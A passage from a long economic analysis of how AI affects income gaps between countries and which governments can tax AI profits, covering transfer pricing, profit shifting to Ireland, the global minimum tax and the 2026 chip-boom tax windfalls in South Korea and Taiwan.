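But an importing country pays foreigners for AI even when the suppliers earn no rent. The estimates are therefore too high for importers and too low for countries such as the United States and South Korea, which receive the payments. If fees took $100 of every $160 in benefit, as in the Brazilian example, a gain of 0.9 points a year would shrink to roughly 0.34, and one of 0.1 to roughly 0.04.

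Current fees are much lower than that. Anthropic and OpenAI took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of world GDP. That leaves out Google and the cloud companies, and the total is growing fast. Open-weight models would keep the fees down, though a country that runs them on its own servers still has to buy the chips from abroad. (Licence fees can also reduce what an importing country collects in tax, a separate problem from the loss of income.)

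AI can also replace what a country sells. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* points to India and the Philippines, where call centres and IT services have provided the kind of growth that factories provided elsewhere. Suppose a Portuguese bank pays a call centre in Manila $160 for work that an AI service can do for $100. The bank switches and saves $60. The Philippines loses $160 of export income and gets back only what the workers earn in their next jobs.

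The call centre might keep the contract by using the AI itself, with a few staff for difficult calls, and charging the bank $120. The AI company would then get $100 and the Philippines would keep $20, down from nearly $160. Filippucci and colleagues mention that companies may bring such work home, but their model doesn't include it.

The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) is more optimistic. It estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income countries. AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, close to the 18.7 per cent in high-income countries.

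These averages are a poor guide to a country that specialises in the exposed work. A million call-centre jobs are a small part of a large workforce, but they bring in foreign currency that the country needs to pay for oil, machinery and AI. A typical farming country has less to lose or gain from AI in this kind of work.

### How unevenly countries use AI

The trade model relies on forecasts of adoption. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), an IMF working paper, instead uses data on what people already do with AI. The data come from five samples, each of about a million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from January 2025 to February 2026. Anthropic's software matches each conversation to a task from a standard list of occupations, and the last three samples also record the country.

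For each task, Fan and Nguyen multiply the number of conversations by the hours saved and by the local hourly wage. Changing a piece of software takes a person about 3.5 hours without AI and 18 minutes with it, a saving of about 3.2 hours. For answering a customer's question, the saving is 0.3 hours. They estimate Claude's market share at 25 per cent, so they scale up its roughly 200 million conversations a week to 800 million for all AI services. They estimate that the time saved in 86 countries is worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 per cent of those countries' combined GDP.

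That total is hard to believe. It works out at about $65 per conversation, or almost $3,000 a month for each of Claude's 18.9 million monthly users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that American chatbot users valued the service at an average of $124.50 a month. The two measures differ because employers receive much of the benefit when staff work faster, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Claude estimated the hours saved, and the method values every conversation as if it replaced paid work. Help with a student's coursework, for example, counts as about two and a half hours of a teacher's time. Fan and Nguyen call the total indicative and give a range of $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion for different assumptions about the size of the market.

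The comparison between countries is more useful, since an error that inflates every country's figure by the same proportion leaves it unchanged.

| Countries | Value of time saved, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| High-income | 4.2% |
| Middle-income | 0.6% |
| Low-income | 0.1% |

The gap exists mainly because people in poorer countries do much less of their work with AI. Low wages explain little of it, because a poor country also has a lower GDP. The table may still exaggerate the gap. Fan and Nguyen apply the same market share everywhere, so they undercount AI use in places where people prefer ChatGPT or a Chinese model. The table omits China because Anthropic doesn't operate there.

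They also measure which workers in each country save the time. Their concentration index is 0 when AI saves time for all occupations in proportion to their size, and close to 1 when only the best-paid occupations benefit. It is 0.49 in the United States, 0.78 in Kenya, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania, where fewer than 5 per cent of workers have professional jobs. Even in the United States, professionals are 23 per cent of workers but account for 84 per cent of the hours saved.

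Part of the difference comes from the data. Anthropic hides tasks that appear in only a few conversations in a country. In a small country, this can leave little besides the most common tasks, such as programming. In 20 of the 81 countries with figures for all three periods, every remaining conversation fell into a single group of occupations. The index fell in 43 of the 81 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, compared with 23 in the previous three months. AI may therefore be starting to reach more kinds of workers, although Claude's customers have also become more varied.

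In Africa, the gains from AI depend heavily on basic infrastructure and skills. The IMF's *Unlocking the Potential* (2026) lists unreliable electricity, poor internet connections, scarce technical skills and weak regulatory capacity as the main obstacles to AI in sub-Saharan Africa. *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa’s economy 4 percent if power, internet improve*, a Reuters story in Bonik Barta, reports that the IMF expects gains of only 0.2 per cent over the next decade in many of these countries if governments don't act.

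The Center for Global Development reports that only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet, and that fixed broadband there costs 31 per cent of average monthly income, compared with 1 per cent in high-income countries. A clinic that has electricity for six hours a day would gain little from an AI subscription, even one that would pay for itself in Lisbon.

These problems are also why the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that developing countries needn't build huge general models but do have to adapt the AI tools they import to local languages and institutions. Fan and Nguyen's results are consistent with this, since concentration fell faster in countries where English is an official language. They suspect the models have learned more about how those countries work.

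### If the world splits into blocs

All these estimates assume that a country can buy AI from any supplier. Eichengreen, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *AI in a Fragmenting World*, examine what happens if rivalry between the major powers restricts that choice. In their analysis, division into blocs slows the spread of AI by raising trade costs, limiting flows of technology and data, splitting up digital services and discouraging cross-border investment. Each of these effects hurts importers more than countries that can build AI at home.

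Their more surprising result is that "connector" economies, which keep up trade and technology links with several partners at once, can end up better off than if the world had not split at all, because they can attract business that the blocs no longer do directly with each other. Eichengreen and colleagues focus particularly on the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan. A Gulf state, for example, might buy American chips, run Chinese models on some of them and sell computing to its neighbours.

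Being a connector works only while the major powers allow it. Whoever supplies the chips can make the customer choose a side, and a small country has little to bargain with. Not every country can be a connector, since the business connectors gain must come from elsewhere. A connector also needs skilled people, local capacity and low trade costs to profit, and the countries with the weakest AI adoption lack these.

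*Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) argues that barriers to capital lower total adoption and productivity and widen the differences between countries, because a small group of countries supplies the specialised equipment and money that AI needs. The losses differ between households as well as between countries.

### Will AI narrow the gap between rich and poor countries?

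Trade theory gives a reason to think AI will favour countries with fewer graduates. In the Heckscher–Ohlin model, a standard model of international trade, rich countries are rich because they have more skilled workers, and trade equalises the wage of each type of worker around the world. If AI does the work of skilled people, skilled work becomes abundant and its price falls, while unskilled workers, now relatively scarce, earn more.

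A hypothetical example shows how the argument works and where it can fail. Two people live in the North and eight in the South. One northerner and one southerner are skilled and earn $60 a day, and everyone else earns $10. Then AI becomes able to do skilled work and doubles the world's output from $200 to $400 a day. Everyone now earns $20 a day in wages, and the other $200 is AI rent.

| | Income per person, North | Income per person, South | Ratio |
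|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $35 | $16.25 | 2.2 |
| With AI, North owns 80% of the rents | $100 | $25 | 4.0 |
| With AI, South owns 50% of the rents | $70 | $32.50 | 2.2 |
| With AI sold at cost, no rents | $40 | $40 | 1.0 |

In this model, the South is better off in absolute terms in every case with AI. Wages converge completely, but incomes diverge if the North owns most of the rents. The South would have to own half of the rents to keep the gap where it was. If competition removes the rents, the two regions end up equal. Whether AI narrows the gap therefore depends almost entirely on how much AI companies can charge above cost and who owns them.

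In reality, the gap between countries also comes from infrastructure, institutions and technology, and skilled wages vary widely around the world. The model's conclusion about wages depends on AI replacing skilled workers. If AI mostly makes them more productive, their pay rises and countries with many graduates pull further ahead.

The United Nations Development Programme expects the gap between countries to widen. Its report *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the steam engine, which spread unevenly in the nineteenth century and left some regions far richer than others. According to the report, countries differ in their ability to use AI and to cope with its effects. About a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are offline, and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic calculation in a spreadsheet. Meanwhile, six economies in the region have more than 3,000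 newly funded AI firms between them.

There is strong evidence that countries differ in their ability to use AI. In an IMF model by Li, Melina and colleagues (2025), AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries, and better preparation and access would not fully close the difference. Filippucci and colleagues also expect AI to widen income gaps between OECD countries. They calculate that adoption matters more than the mix of industries. If every country adopted AI as fast as the United States, the smallest national gain in labour productivity would be about 0.7 percentage points a year instead of 0.1.

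The claim about coping is less clear. Based on the World Bank's figures, AI seems to threaten about three times as large a share of jobs in rich countries as in poor ones, so poor countries face less disruption overall. But a laid-off clerk in Manila mostly lacks the unemployment insurance and retraining scheme that one in Germany has. The UNDP reports that about 4.7 per cent of women's jobs and 2.4 per cent of men's are highly exposed to automation.

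The two arguments mostly concern different periods. Over the next ten years, AI will probably help skilled workers more often than it replaces them, and firms in rich countries will use it much more than firms elsewhere. So the gap is likely to grow, even if almost every country gains something. The effect that trade theorists describe will occur only if AI replaces skilled work on a large scale and is available everywhere at a similar price. In that case, the wages of doctors and programmers in rich countries will fall towards those of other workers, and who owns the AI will matter more than education.

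The total gain from AI depends little on whether poorer countries catch up. According to eTrade for all's account of the World Trade Organization's 2025 report, AI raises world GDP by 12 to 13 per cent by 2040 across several scenarios that differ in how far poorer countries close the technology gap. Rich countries can therefore do well without poorer ones catching up, so they have little economic reason to fund it.

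Importing countries will face different problems. Tanzania uses so little AI that it pays hardly any rent to foreigners, and reliable electricity would do more for it than a stake in an AI company. Brazil and India are likely to become large customers much sooner, so they have more reason to worry about the price.

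## Which governments can tax AI profits?

A country that buys a lot of AI usually can't tax the profit on those sales. International tax rules give the right to tax most of that profit to the countries where the AI company has its headquarters, staff or intellectual property, and the company can choose where to keep its intellectual property.

### How countries divide a multinational's profit

When an American company sells to a Brazilian customer, Brazil is the source country, where the income arises, and the United States is the residence country, where the company is based. Under most tax treaties, a source country can tax a foreign company's business profit only if the company has a physical presence there, such as an office, a factory or staff who conclude contracts. This rule made sense when selling abroad required a branch or a warehouse, but an AI laboratory can serve every customer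 in Brazil from servers in another country.

The system goes back a century, to negotiations at the League of Nations. Schultz and Cobham, in *A 500-billion-dollar decision for the world*, argue that it has always favoured the rich countries where most multinationals are based. (They write for the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax avoidance.)

Each subsidiary of a multinational files accounts as if it were an independent business. The subsidiaries sell things to one another, and the prices they charge, called transfer prices, determine how much profit each reports. The arm's-length rule requires them to charge what unrelated companies would have agreed. That amount is easy to work out for a standard memory chip, which has a market price, and very hard for something only one company has. Clausing (2026), in *The future of US international corporate tax reform*, adds that a multinational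 exists because its parts earn more together than they would separately. Comparing the parts with independent companies can't show which of them earned the extra profit.

A multinational group often pays its local offices their costs plus a small margin, so the source country taxes only an ordinary return and the rent goes to the subsidiary that owns the patents or software, such as the AI model. Suppose the AI company in the invented Brazilian example opens a sales office in São Paulo. The office spends $4 on this sale and the parent pays it $4.20. Brazil can then tax a profit of 20 cents, which brings in about 7 cents at its rate of 34 per cent. The cloud operator can also pay a subsidiary in Chile the cost of running the data centre plus a small margin, and Chile then taxes that margin.

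### The tax on a $10 profit

The table shows the tax on the AI company's $10 profit from the $100 sale in that example, excluding American state taxes. The figures are for a company with no office in Brazil and no past losses to deduct, though Anthropic and OpenAI have plenty of past losses.

| Where the company books the $10 | Tax to the United States | Tax to the booking country | Profit tax to Brazil |
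|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ordinary rate of 21% | $2.10 | (same) | $0 |
| United States, with the deduction for foreign-derived income | $1.40 | (same) | $0 |
| A country taxing at 15% | $0 | $1.50 | $0 |
| Cayman Islands, no profit tax | $1.26 | $0 | $0 |

The deduction in the second row is for American companies that sell to foreign customers from the United States. They can deduct 33.34 per cent of the income from those sales, which lowers the federal rate on it to about 14 per cent, according to Thomson Reuters. The deduction was previously 37.5 per cent, according to the Federal Register, and was due to fall to 21.875 per cent in 2026 until Congress set it at the current level.

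In the last two rows, a foreign subsidiary earns the profit and the United States taxes the American parent on it. The parent can deduct 40 per cent of such income, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Foreign-derived Deduction Eligible Income and Net Cfc Tested Income*. The remaining $6 is taxed at 21 per cent, which comes to $1.26. The parent can then subtract from that bill most of the tax its subsidiary paid abroad, which reduces the American bill to zero in the third row. The Cayman subsidiary paid no tax, so its parent owes the full $1.26.

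An American company that qualifies for the export deduction therefore saves little or nothing by moving this $10 abroad. The choice matters more to governments, because it determines whether the United States collects $1.40 or Ireland collects $1.50.

Brazil collects no profit tax from the AI company in any of these cases. It could tax the payment through a withholding tax or a digital services tax, but those apply to the $100 of revenue whether or not the seller makes a profit. Brazil can also tax the profits of its own firm. If the firm keeps its $60 gain as profit, Brazil's 34 per cent rate brings in about $20, far more than any government collects from the AI company. But competition may force the firm to pass much of that gain on to customers, and Brazil would collect no profit tax on the part passed on.

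### Why a model is easy to move on paper

TSMC can't move its factories out of Taiwan to save tax. An AI model is a file and a set of legal rights, so moving it takes a contract, while the researchers stay in San Francisco and the servers stay where they are. The process could work like this, with invented figures:

1. An American laboratory sells an Irish subsidiary the right to use its next model outside the United States for $2 billion, before anyone knows how good the model will be.
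2. The model does well and earns $5 billion from foreign customers, after all running costs.
3. Customers pay the Irish subsidiary, which gives the local sales offices their costs and a small margin.
4. Ireland taxes about $3 billion of profit and the United States taxes $2 billion.

A tax inspector checking the $2 billion price would look for a similar sale between unrelated companies and probably find none, because laboratories don't sell all the foreign rights to their best models to outsiders. Valuing the model from its expected profits is hardly better, because the result depends so much on the return investors require, as Peterson's figures for Anthropic showed. An honest valuer could defend $1 billion or $4 billion for these rights, so the company can lower its tax just by choosing a figure near the favorable end of that range.

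Governments do dispute such prices. Schultz and Cobham cite OECD figures showing that more than half the unresolved tax disputes between countries at the end of 2024 concerned transfer prices or the attribution of profit. Such disputes took almost 31 months on average to settle, and a tax office with a dozen specialists can't fight many of them.

Profit is easier to move abroad in some layers of the AI supply chain than in others. Model developers and chip designers such as Nvidia earn most of their profit from rights and know-how. Memory makers and foundries earn theirs largely from factories and equipment, which are harder to move, so Taiwan and South Korea have a better chance of taxing AI profits than a country whose leading AI company sells software.

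### How much profit goes to tax havens?

*Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, by Gidron, Wier and Zucman, estimates how much profit companies book in tax havens without doing matching business there, by comparing the profit that foreign-owned and local firms report per dollar of wages. In most countries, foreign-owned firms report slightly less than local firms, but in havens they report far more. In 2023, foreign firms in Ireland reported $6.67 of profit per dollar of wages, against roughly 50 cents for local firms, and foreign firms in Puerto Rico reported $14.75.

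The method assumes that, without profit shifting, foreign firms in a haven would make the same profit per dollar of wages as local firms there. Local firms in Ireland make 50 cents per dollar of wages, so a foreign firm there with wages of $1 billion and reported profits of $6.67 billion is estimated to have earned $0.5 billion in Ireland and shifted the other $6.17 billion from elsewhere.

The researchers trace where the money came from using records of the royalties, management fees and interest that companies pay across borders. In 2015, unusually large payments of these kinds to tax havens totaled $649 billion. The wage comparison gives a similar figure for that year, $616 billion of excess profit, so the two methods support each other.

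| | 2015 | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit moved to tax havens | $616bn | $822bn | $1,038bn |
| Share of all foreign profits | 36% | 34% | 34% |
| Share for American multinationals | 46% | 51% | 41% |
| Share for other multinationals | 31% | 27% | 31% |
| Corporate tax revenue lost | 8.4% | 8.1% | 7.6% |

Foreign profits here are what companies earn outside their home country. The 7.6 per cent loss in 2023 was $267 billion. In 1975, companies moved only about 4 per cent of their foreign profits to havens, and foreign profits were also a smaller part of the economy. The share moved to havens rose from about 22 to 36 per cent between 2010 and 2015. Gidron and colleagues suggest that the growth of the American technology giants may explain this rise, but they haven't tested the idea.

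The American tax reform of 2017 cut the federal rate from 35 to 21 per cent and introduced a minimum tax on some foreign income. Since then, American companies have moved a smaller share of their foreign profits to tax havens, while other companies have moved a larger share. The worldwide share had been rising for decades and would have passed 40 per cent on its old trend, but it was therefore about the same in 2023 as in 2018. Gidron and colleagues warn that a few years of data can't prove that the reform caused the change. Clausing partly attributes it to the global minimum tax, which countries agreed in 2021 and companies could anticipate.

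The share of corporate tax revenue lost to profit shifting varies widely between countries. In 2023 it was 34 per cent in Germany, 23 per cent in Britain, 10 per cent in Brazil, 7 per cent in the United States and 3 per cent in South Korea. The Korean figure fits the idea that factories make profit harder to move, but it doesn't prove it, since Korea and Germany differ in many other ways.

Critics of such estimates mainly object to the comparison with local firms, because an Irish builder or supermarket has little in common with a company that sells software worldwide. A superstar firm has high profits relative to its wage bill wherever it operates, so the method would count most of its Irish profit as shifted even if its best engineers worked in Dublin. Gidron and colleagues reply that differences in industry, capital and research spending can't explain the gap in American data. That answers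 much of the objection, but research spending is a poor guide to the value of a product that earns far more than it cost to develop, as AI products sometimes do.

Another criticism is that such data can count the same profit twice when it passes through several subsidiaries. One of Microsoft's Irish holding companies, for example, reported a $22.8 billion profit for one year, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft Irish dividends top $41bn* (2025), but most of its income was dividends from another Irish subsidiary that had already reported the profit and paid tax on it. Gidron and colleagues say the national accounts they use avoid this problem. The tax loss is less certain than the amount of profit shifted, because without havens some companies would move real work to low-tax countries instead.

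American tax returns, which don't depend on the wage comparison, also show profit shifting. Clausing finds that American multinationals reported more profit in Singapore in 2023 than in China, India, Japan and South Korea combined. Singapore has only about 6 million people, so companies are clearly shifting some profit there, though the exact amount is debatable.

### Microsoft's Irish profits

Microsoft is the best-documented of the companies that sell AI, because European Union rules required it to publish figures by country in 2026. These figures combine AI with Windows, Office and games, so they show how Microsoft arranges its foreign sales in general. The table comes from Microsoft's *Report on Corporate Income Tax Information* for the year to June 2025.

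| | Ireland | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit before tax | $47.1bn | $0.66bn | $0.49bn |
| Profit as share of revenue | 24% | 6% | 7% |
| Employees | 6,654 | 3,471 | 2,568 |
| Profit per employee | $7.1m | $190,000 | $189,000 |
| Tax due for the year | $6.6bn | $0.22bn | $0.13bn |

In Austria, Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, Microsoft's profit was between 5 and 6 per cent of revenue. Markets this different are unlikely to have such similar margins by chance. Microsoft probably pays its national sales companies a standard margin and leaves the rest of the profit in Ireland, where one of its subsidiaries, Microsoft Ireland Research, holds intellectual property.

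Jeff Bullwinkel, a Microsoft lawyer, defends the company's tax structure in *Context on our country-by-country tax footprint*, writing that it reflects where the company employs people, invests, holds assets and bears risks. He also notes that Microsoft paid $6.3 billion of income tax in the European Union that year. The company's table shows that nearly nine-tenths of that went to Ireland.

FACT Coalition's *Ireland, AI and Microsoft's Vanishing Tax Bill*, a post by an American group that campaigns against tax havens, reports that Microsoft saved almost $3.5 billion by booking profits in Ireland in the year to June 2026. The figure agrees with the company's annual report, which attributes 81 per cent of its foreign profit, or about $50 billion, to its Irish centre (Microsoft, 2026). The lower Irish rate saved $4.3 billion, which matches taxing that profit at 12.5 instead of 21 per cent.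 Other Irish items, which may include Ireland's top-up to the 15 per cent minimum, added $0.8 billion in tax, leaving a net saving of about $3.5 billion.

FACT Coalition also reports that Microsoft paid more cash tax to Ireland than to the American federal government, although it earned much more in the United States. This is correct: Microsoft paid $6.50 billion to Ireland and $6.25 billion to the federal government. But it paid another $2.9 billion to American states, and cash payments can relate to earlier years. Besides the Irish saving, Microsoft's overall tax bill reflected $5.1 billion of American tax on low-taxed foreign income and a $9.2 billion reduction from credits for foreign taxes. Its overall tax rate was 19.4 per cent, slightly below the American federal rate of 21 per cent.

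Germany, Brazil and other customer countries may have as much reason to complain as the United States. In the same report, Microsoft says customers outside the United States provided $161 billion of its revenue, or 49 per cent, while 38 per cent of its profit was foreign. So most of the Irish profit could come from sales to those customers. The arm's-length rule can't settle whether the stronger claim to tax it belongs to the country where Microsoft developed the software or to the countries whose customers paid for it.

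The US Internal Revenue Service thinks Microsoft moved too much profit abroad. In 2023 it asked for $28.9 billion in extra tax for 2004 to 2013, mainly because it disagreed with the prices Microsoft's subsidiaries charged one another. Microsoft is contesting this, and the years 2014 to 2017 are still under audit. If disputes over the price of an AI model's foreign rights take as long to settle, governments will still be arguing in the 2040s about what those rights were worth in 2026.

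### Deducting the cost of a data centre immediately

The United States currently collects little tax on AI profits. American law lets companies deduct the full cost of servers and similar equipment in the year they buy them, instead of spreading it over the years they use them. Microsoft owed $2.46 billion in federal tax for the year on American profits of about $101 billion, according to *Microsoft Reports a 2.44 Percent Federal Tax Rate* (Gardner, 2026). At the normal 21 per cent rate, it would have owed about $21 billion. Gardner, of the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a think tank that favours higher corporate taxes, attributes two-thirds of the reduction to early deductions.

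FACT Coalition estimates that Microsoft postponed up to $12 billion in tax through depreciation. The estimate matches Microsoft's annual report, in which the total tax postponed this way rose from $5.7 billion to $17.7 billion in a year. FACT Coalition also gives domestic federal tax rates of 8.0 per cent for Google, 3.5 per cent for Meta and 1.4 per cent for Amazon.

Most of this tax reduction is a delay. At a 21 per cent tax rate, a company that buys $100 of servers and deducts $20 a year for five years saves $4.20 of tax each year. If it deducts everything at once, it saves the same $21 in the first year, which is worth about $3.50 more at an interest rate of 10 per cent. While the company's spending grows every year, new deductions replace the old ones and its tax bill stays low. It pays the delayed tax when construction slows.

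Letting companies deduct the cost of investments immediately can also be a good way to tax rents. Suppose a data centre costs $100 and investors want a return of 10 per cent a year. The government gives up $21 of tax at the start.

- If the data centre brings in $110 after a year and then wears out, the government collects $23.10, which is worth $21 at the start. A project that earns only an ordinary return therefore pays no tax overall.
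- If it brings in $150, the government collects $31.50, worth $28.64 at the start. The gain of $7.64 is 21 per cent of the rent.

Clausing wants to move the American system closer to such a tax on pure profits, which would also mean ending the deduction for interest. But the tax works only if the income stays in the country that gave the deduction. If the company books $40 of the $150 in Ireland, the United States taxes only $110 and gains no net revenue, although the project earned a large rent. The FACT Coalition worries that the United States will help pay for the data centres and then fail to tax the profits.

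### The 2021 agreement and the American exemption

In 2021, more than 135 countries agreed on a two-part change to international tax rules. Pillar One, the part meant for countries in Brazil's position, would have let them tax some of the profit of the largest multinationals, even those with no physical presence there. It would have divided a quarter of any profit above 10 per cent of revenue among the countries where the customers were. Microsoft's latest profit was $166 billion, half its revenue, so customer countries could have taxed about $33 billion of it. Loss-making companies such as OpenAI would have owed nothing. The AI company in the invented example would also have owed nothing, because its $10 profit on $100 of revenue is exactly 10 per cent. Pillar One never came into force, and some countries tax digital companies' revenue instead.

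Pillar Two, the global minimum tax, sets a floor of 15 per cent in each country where a large multinational books profit. Three rules work together:

1. The country where the subsidiary operates can raise its own tax on the group to 15 per cent.
2. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can collect the difference.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it. This is the undertaxed profits rule.

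The last rule meant that a country couldn't protect its companies by refusing to join. Clausing reports that 49 countries had adopted the minimum tax by early 2026, and cites an OECD estimate that it would cut profit shifting by about half. But the tax would not have raised much for Brazil in the $10 example, because the third rule divides the money according to where a group has staff and physical assets.

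On 5 January 2026, the countries in the agreement exempted multinationals with American parents from the second and third rules, after the United States threatened retaliation. The official reason was that American law already taxes these companies' domestic and foreign profits adequately, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The exemption applies from the start of 2026 (Debevoise, *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals*, 2026). The accounting firm RSM reports that only the United States qualified when countries approved the exemption. The OECD will finish a review by 2029, according to the law firm Skadden (2026).

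The exemption does not change the first rule. American groups still owe the minimum taxes that individual countries charge on profits booked there, so Ireland can still collect 15 per cent of Microsoft's Irish profits. The full rules also still apply to American groups for 2024 and 2025, according to the accounting firm Grant Thornton.

The main loss is the separate test for each country, because the American minimum tax pools a company's foreign income. A group that earns $100 in Germany, taxed at 30 per cent, and $100 in the Cayman Islands, which has no corporate income tax, pays an average rate of 15 per cent.

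| | American rules | Pillar Two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tax in Germany | $30 | $30 |
| Minimum tax on the Cayman profit | $0 | $15 |
| Total | $30 | $45 |

The American minimum tax on the whole $200 is $25.20, and the tax already paid in Germany covers it. High taxes in one country thus shelter profit in another, which makes the Cayman Islands more attractive to this company than they appear from the $1.26 in the earlier table. A haven that mostly hosts American subsidiaries also has less reason to introduce its own minimum tax, since no other country will now collect the tax it forgoes.

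The exemption matters a lot for AI because so many of the firms are American. The full rules apply to SK hynix and Samsung, because South Korea has adopted them, but not to Nvidia, Microsoft and the American laboratories. Clausing thinks other governments may respond to this advantage by weakening their own rules. Nobody can yet measure the effect on profit shifting, because Gidron and colleagues' data end in 2023, before the minimum tax began.

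### Taxing each group as one company

Some campaigners and governments want to replace transfer pricing with unitary taxation. Countries would add up a group's worldwide profit and divide it among themselves using a formula based on things that are hard to move, such as staff and customers. Each country would then tax its share at its own rate.

Schultz and Cobham would divide profit half by employees and half by sales. Brazil could then tax the $5 of the AI company's $10 that depends on sales, and collect $1.70, even if the company had no staff there. The other $5 would be taxable in the countries where the employees work. If the rules still required a physical presence, Brazil would again get nothing.

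They estimate that this system would have raised from $300 billion to more than $500 billion in extra tax worldwide each year from 2016 to 2022. High-income countries would collect about 21 per cent more from multinationals, and low-income countries more than five times as much, though that is only about $4 billion. Counting sales where the customer is, instead of where the seller is, more than doubles the gain for lower-middle-income countries. AI services would make this choice more important, because so many of their sales cross borders without appearing in local accounts.

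The Tax Justice Network campaigns for unitary taxation, so its estimate needs scrutiny. The researchers used OECD data on what multinationals report in each country, but these covered only 34 to 76 per cent of worldwide multinational profits, depending on the year, and they scaled up the figures to cover the rest. Their main estimate applies each country's full official tax rate to the profits it gains, although companies usually pay less. At the rates companies actually pay, the gain is between $215 billion and about $400 billion. The researchers also apply the formula to companies' past activity, although some companies would respond by moving staff or restructuring their sales. Gidron and colleagues estimate $267 billion for havens alone, which suggests that the lower end is reasonable, since unitary taxation would also move profit between ordinary countries.

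Unitary taxation would share losses as well as profits. A company like Alphabet could set its AI spending against its advertising profits in every country, including those that host none of its data centres. Schultz and Cobham find that combining losses would reduce their estimated gains by at most 12.5 per cent, but their data end in 2022, before the AI construction boom.

Governments are negotiating a tax convention at the United Nations, and Schultz and Cobham want it to include a commitment to unitary taxation. Clausing doubts that such efforts will win wide support without the United States. Other countries could adopt unitary taxation without American support, but they would then be applying its formula to American AI companies over the American government's objections.

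## What do the gains and losses of revenue do to governments?

A legal right to tax AI profits is worth little to a government without state capacity, the ability to raise revenue, enforce law and carry out policies. Officials have to find the profits, win disputes over transfer prices and spend the proceeds sensibly. In 2026 AI brought a handful of governments far more money than they had planned for. Over time it may reduce what many others collect in taxes on wages.

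### Why the source of the money matters

The economists Besley and Persson, in *The Origins of State Capacity* (2009), treat state capacity as an investment. A government pays today for tax inspectors, land registers and courts, and the benefit arrives years later, perhaps when its rivals are in office. Put very simply, it keeps investing until

cost today of being able to tax another 1 per cent of income = 1 per cent of future taxable income × value of extra public money

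A government that expects a war has a strong reason to improve tax collection because it values extra public money highly. That reason is weaker when oil revenue has already paid for the government's most urgent projects, and an AI windfall could weaken it in the same way. A fall in taxable wages would also reduce the gain from better tax collection, because there would be less income to tax, although a government short of money would value each extra dollar more.

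Besley and Persson's *Why Do Developing Countries Tax So Little?* (2014) reports that low-income countries typically collect between 10 and 20 per cent of GDP in tax, while high-income countries collect about 40 per cent. In high-income countries, employers collect much of the tax. They deduct income tax and social contributions from each month's pay and tell the tax office what every employee earned. When a firm replaces an employee with a subscription to a foreign AI service, the government loses both the tax deducted from that employee's pay and the record of their earnings.

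A broad tax base also brings in steadier revenue. Among 20 million taxpayers, some lose their jobs while others get a rise, and the gains help offset the losses. If two companies pay a large part of the tax, other taxpayers' gains don't make up for those companies' bad year.

### The windfalls of 2026

South Korea's finance ministry expects to collect 478.6 trillion won ($353 billion) in national taxes in 2026, 28 per cent more than in 2025, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026). Korea Pro's *South Korea's tax windfall gives Seoul new room to spend* (2026) reports that this forecast is 15.2 per cent above the estimate in the supplementary budget from five months earlier.

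About half of the increase is corporate tax, and most of that depends on Samsung and SK hynix. The ministry expects the two companies to make a combined operating profit of 638 trillion won in 2026, up from 91 trillion. A quarter of that profit would be about 160 trillion won in tax, or nearly three-quarters of the corporate tax that the government forecasts for 2027, although part of it falls due in 2026 and deductions will reduce it. The timing of receipts also suggests this dependence. By the end of July, corporate tax receipts were only 4.4 trillion won higher than a year earlier (Jun, *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion*, 2026). Companies then made their interim payments on first-half profits, and by the end of September the increase was 51.9 trillion won (Xinhua, *S. Korea's national tax revenue rises through September*, 2026).

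These receipts have collapsed before. The table combines the 2026 forecast with figures from *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027* (Park, 2026).

| Year | Korean corporate tax |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 103.6 trillion won |
| 2024 | 62.5 trillion won |
| 2026 (forecast) | 136.4 trillion won |
| 2027 (forecast) | 216.7 trillion won |

The 40 per cent fall between 2022 and 2024 came from an ordinary slump in the chip market. Income tax revenue was much steadier over the same years.

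South Korea's government is creating a Future Fund so that it doesn't spend the boom's tax revenue as it arrives. The fund will finance investment in areas such as education and regional development, and cover shortfalls in bad years. The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026) puts its starting capital at 201.5 trillion won (about $152 billion), about a quarter of the 2027 budget. Of this, 158.5 trillion is "windfall revenue" (tax above its long-term trend) and 39.2 trillion is "excess revenue" (tax above the official forecast).

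Jun explains that the ministry calculates the trend from average growth in tax revenue over the past ten years. If the ten-year window moves forward, the boom will raise the trend. Suppose revenue normally grows by 5 per cent a year. One year of 28 per cent growth lifts the ten-year average to 7.3 per cent, and the government will then count more of its chip revenue as normal and feel free to spend it. The government was also still borrowing in 2026. Excluding the social security funds' surplus, it ran a deficit of 32 trillion won in the first nine months.

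Taiwan plans to share part of its windfall by giving each resident NT$10,000 (about $314) in 2027, at a total cost of NT$235.7 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI server boom funds $314 universal cash payout in Taiwan*. That is about 6 per cent of the general revenue the government expects for the year. President Lai Ching-te said the payment would share the "AI dividend", and acknowledged that the boom had not reached many people in services, traditional industries and small businesses. Servers and related goods should make up almost 40 per cent of Taiwan's exports in 2026, up from about 30 per cent in 2025, so the country is becoming more dependent on the industry that funds the payment.

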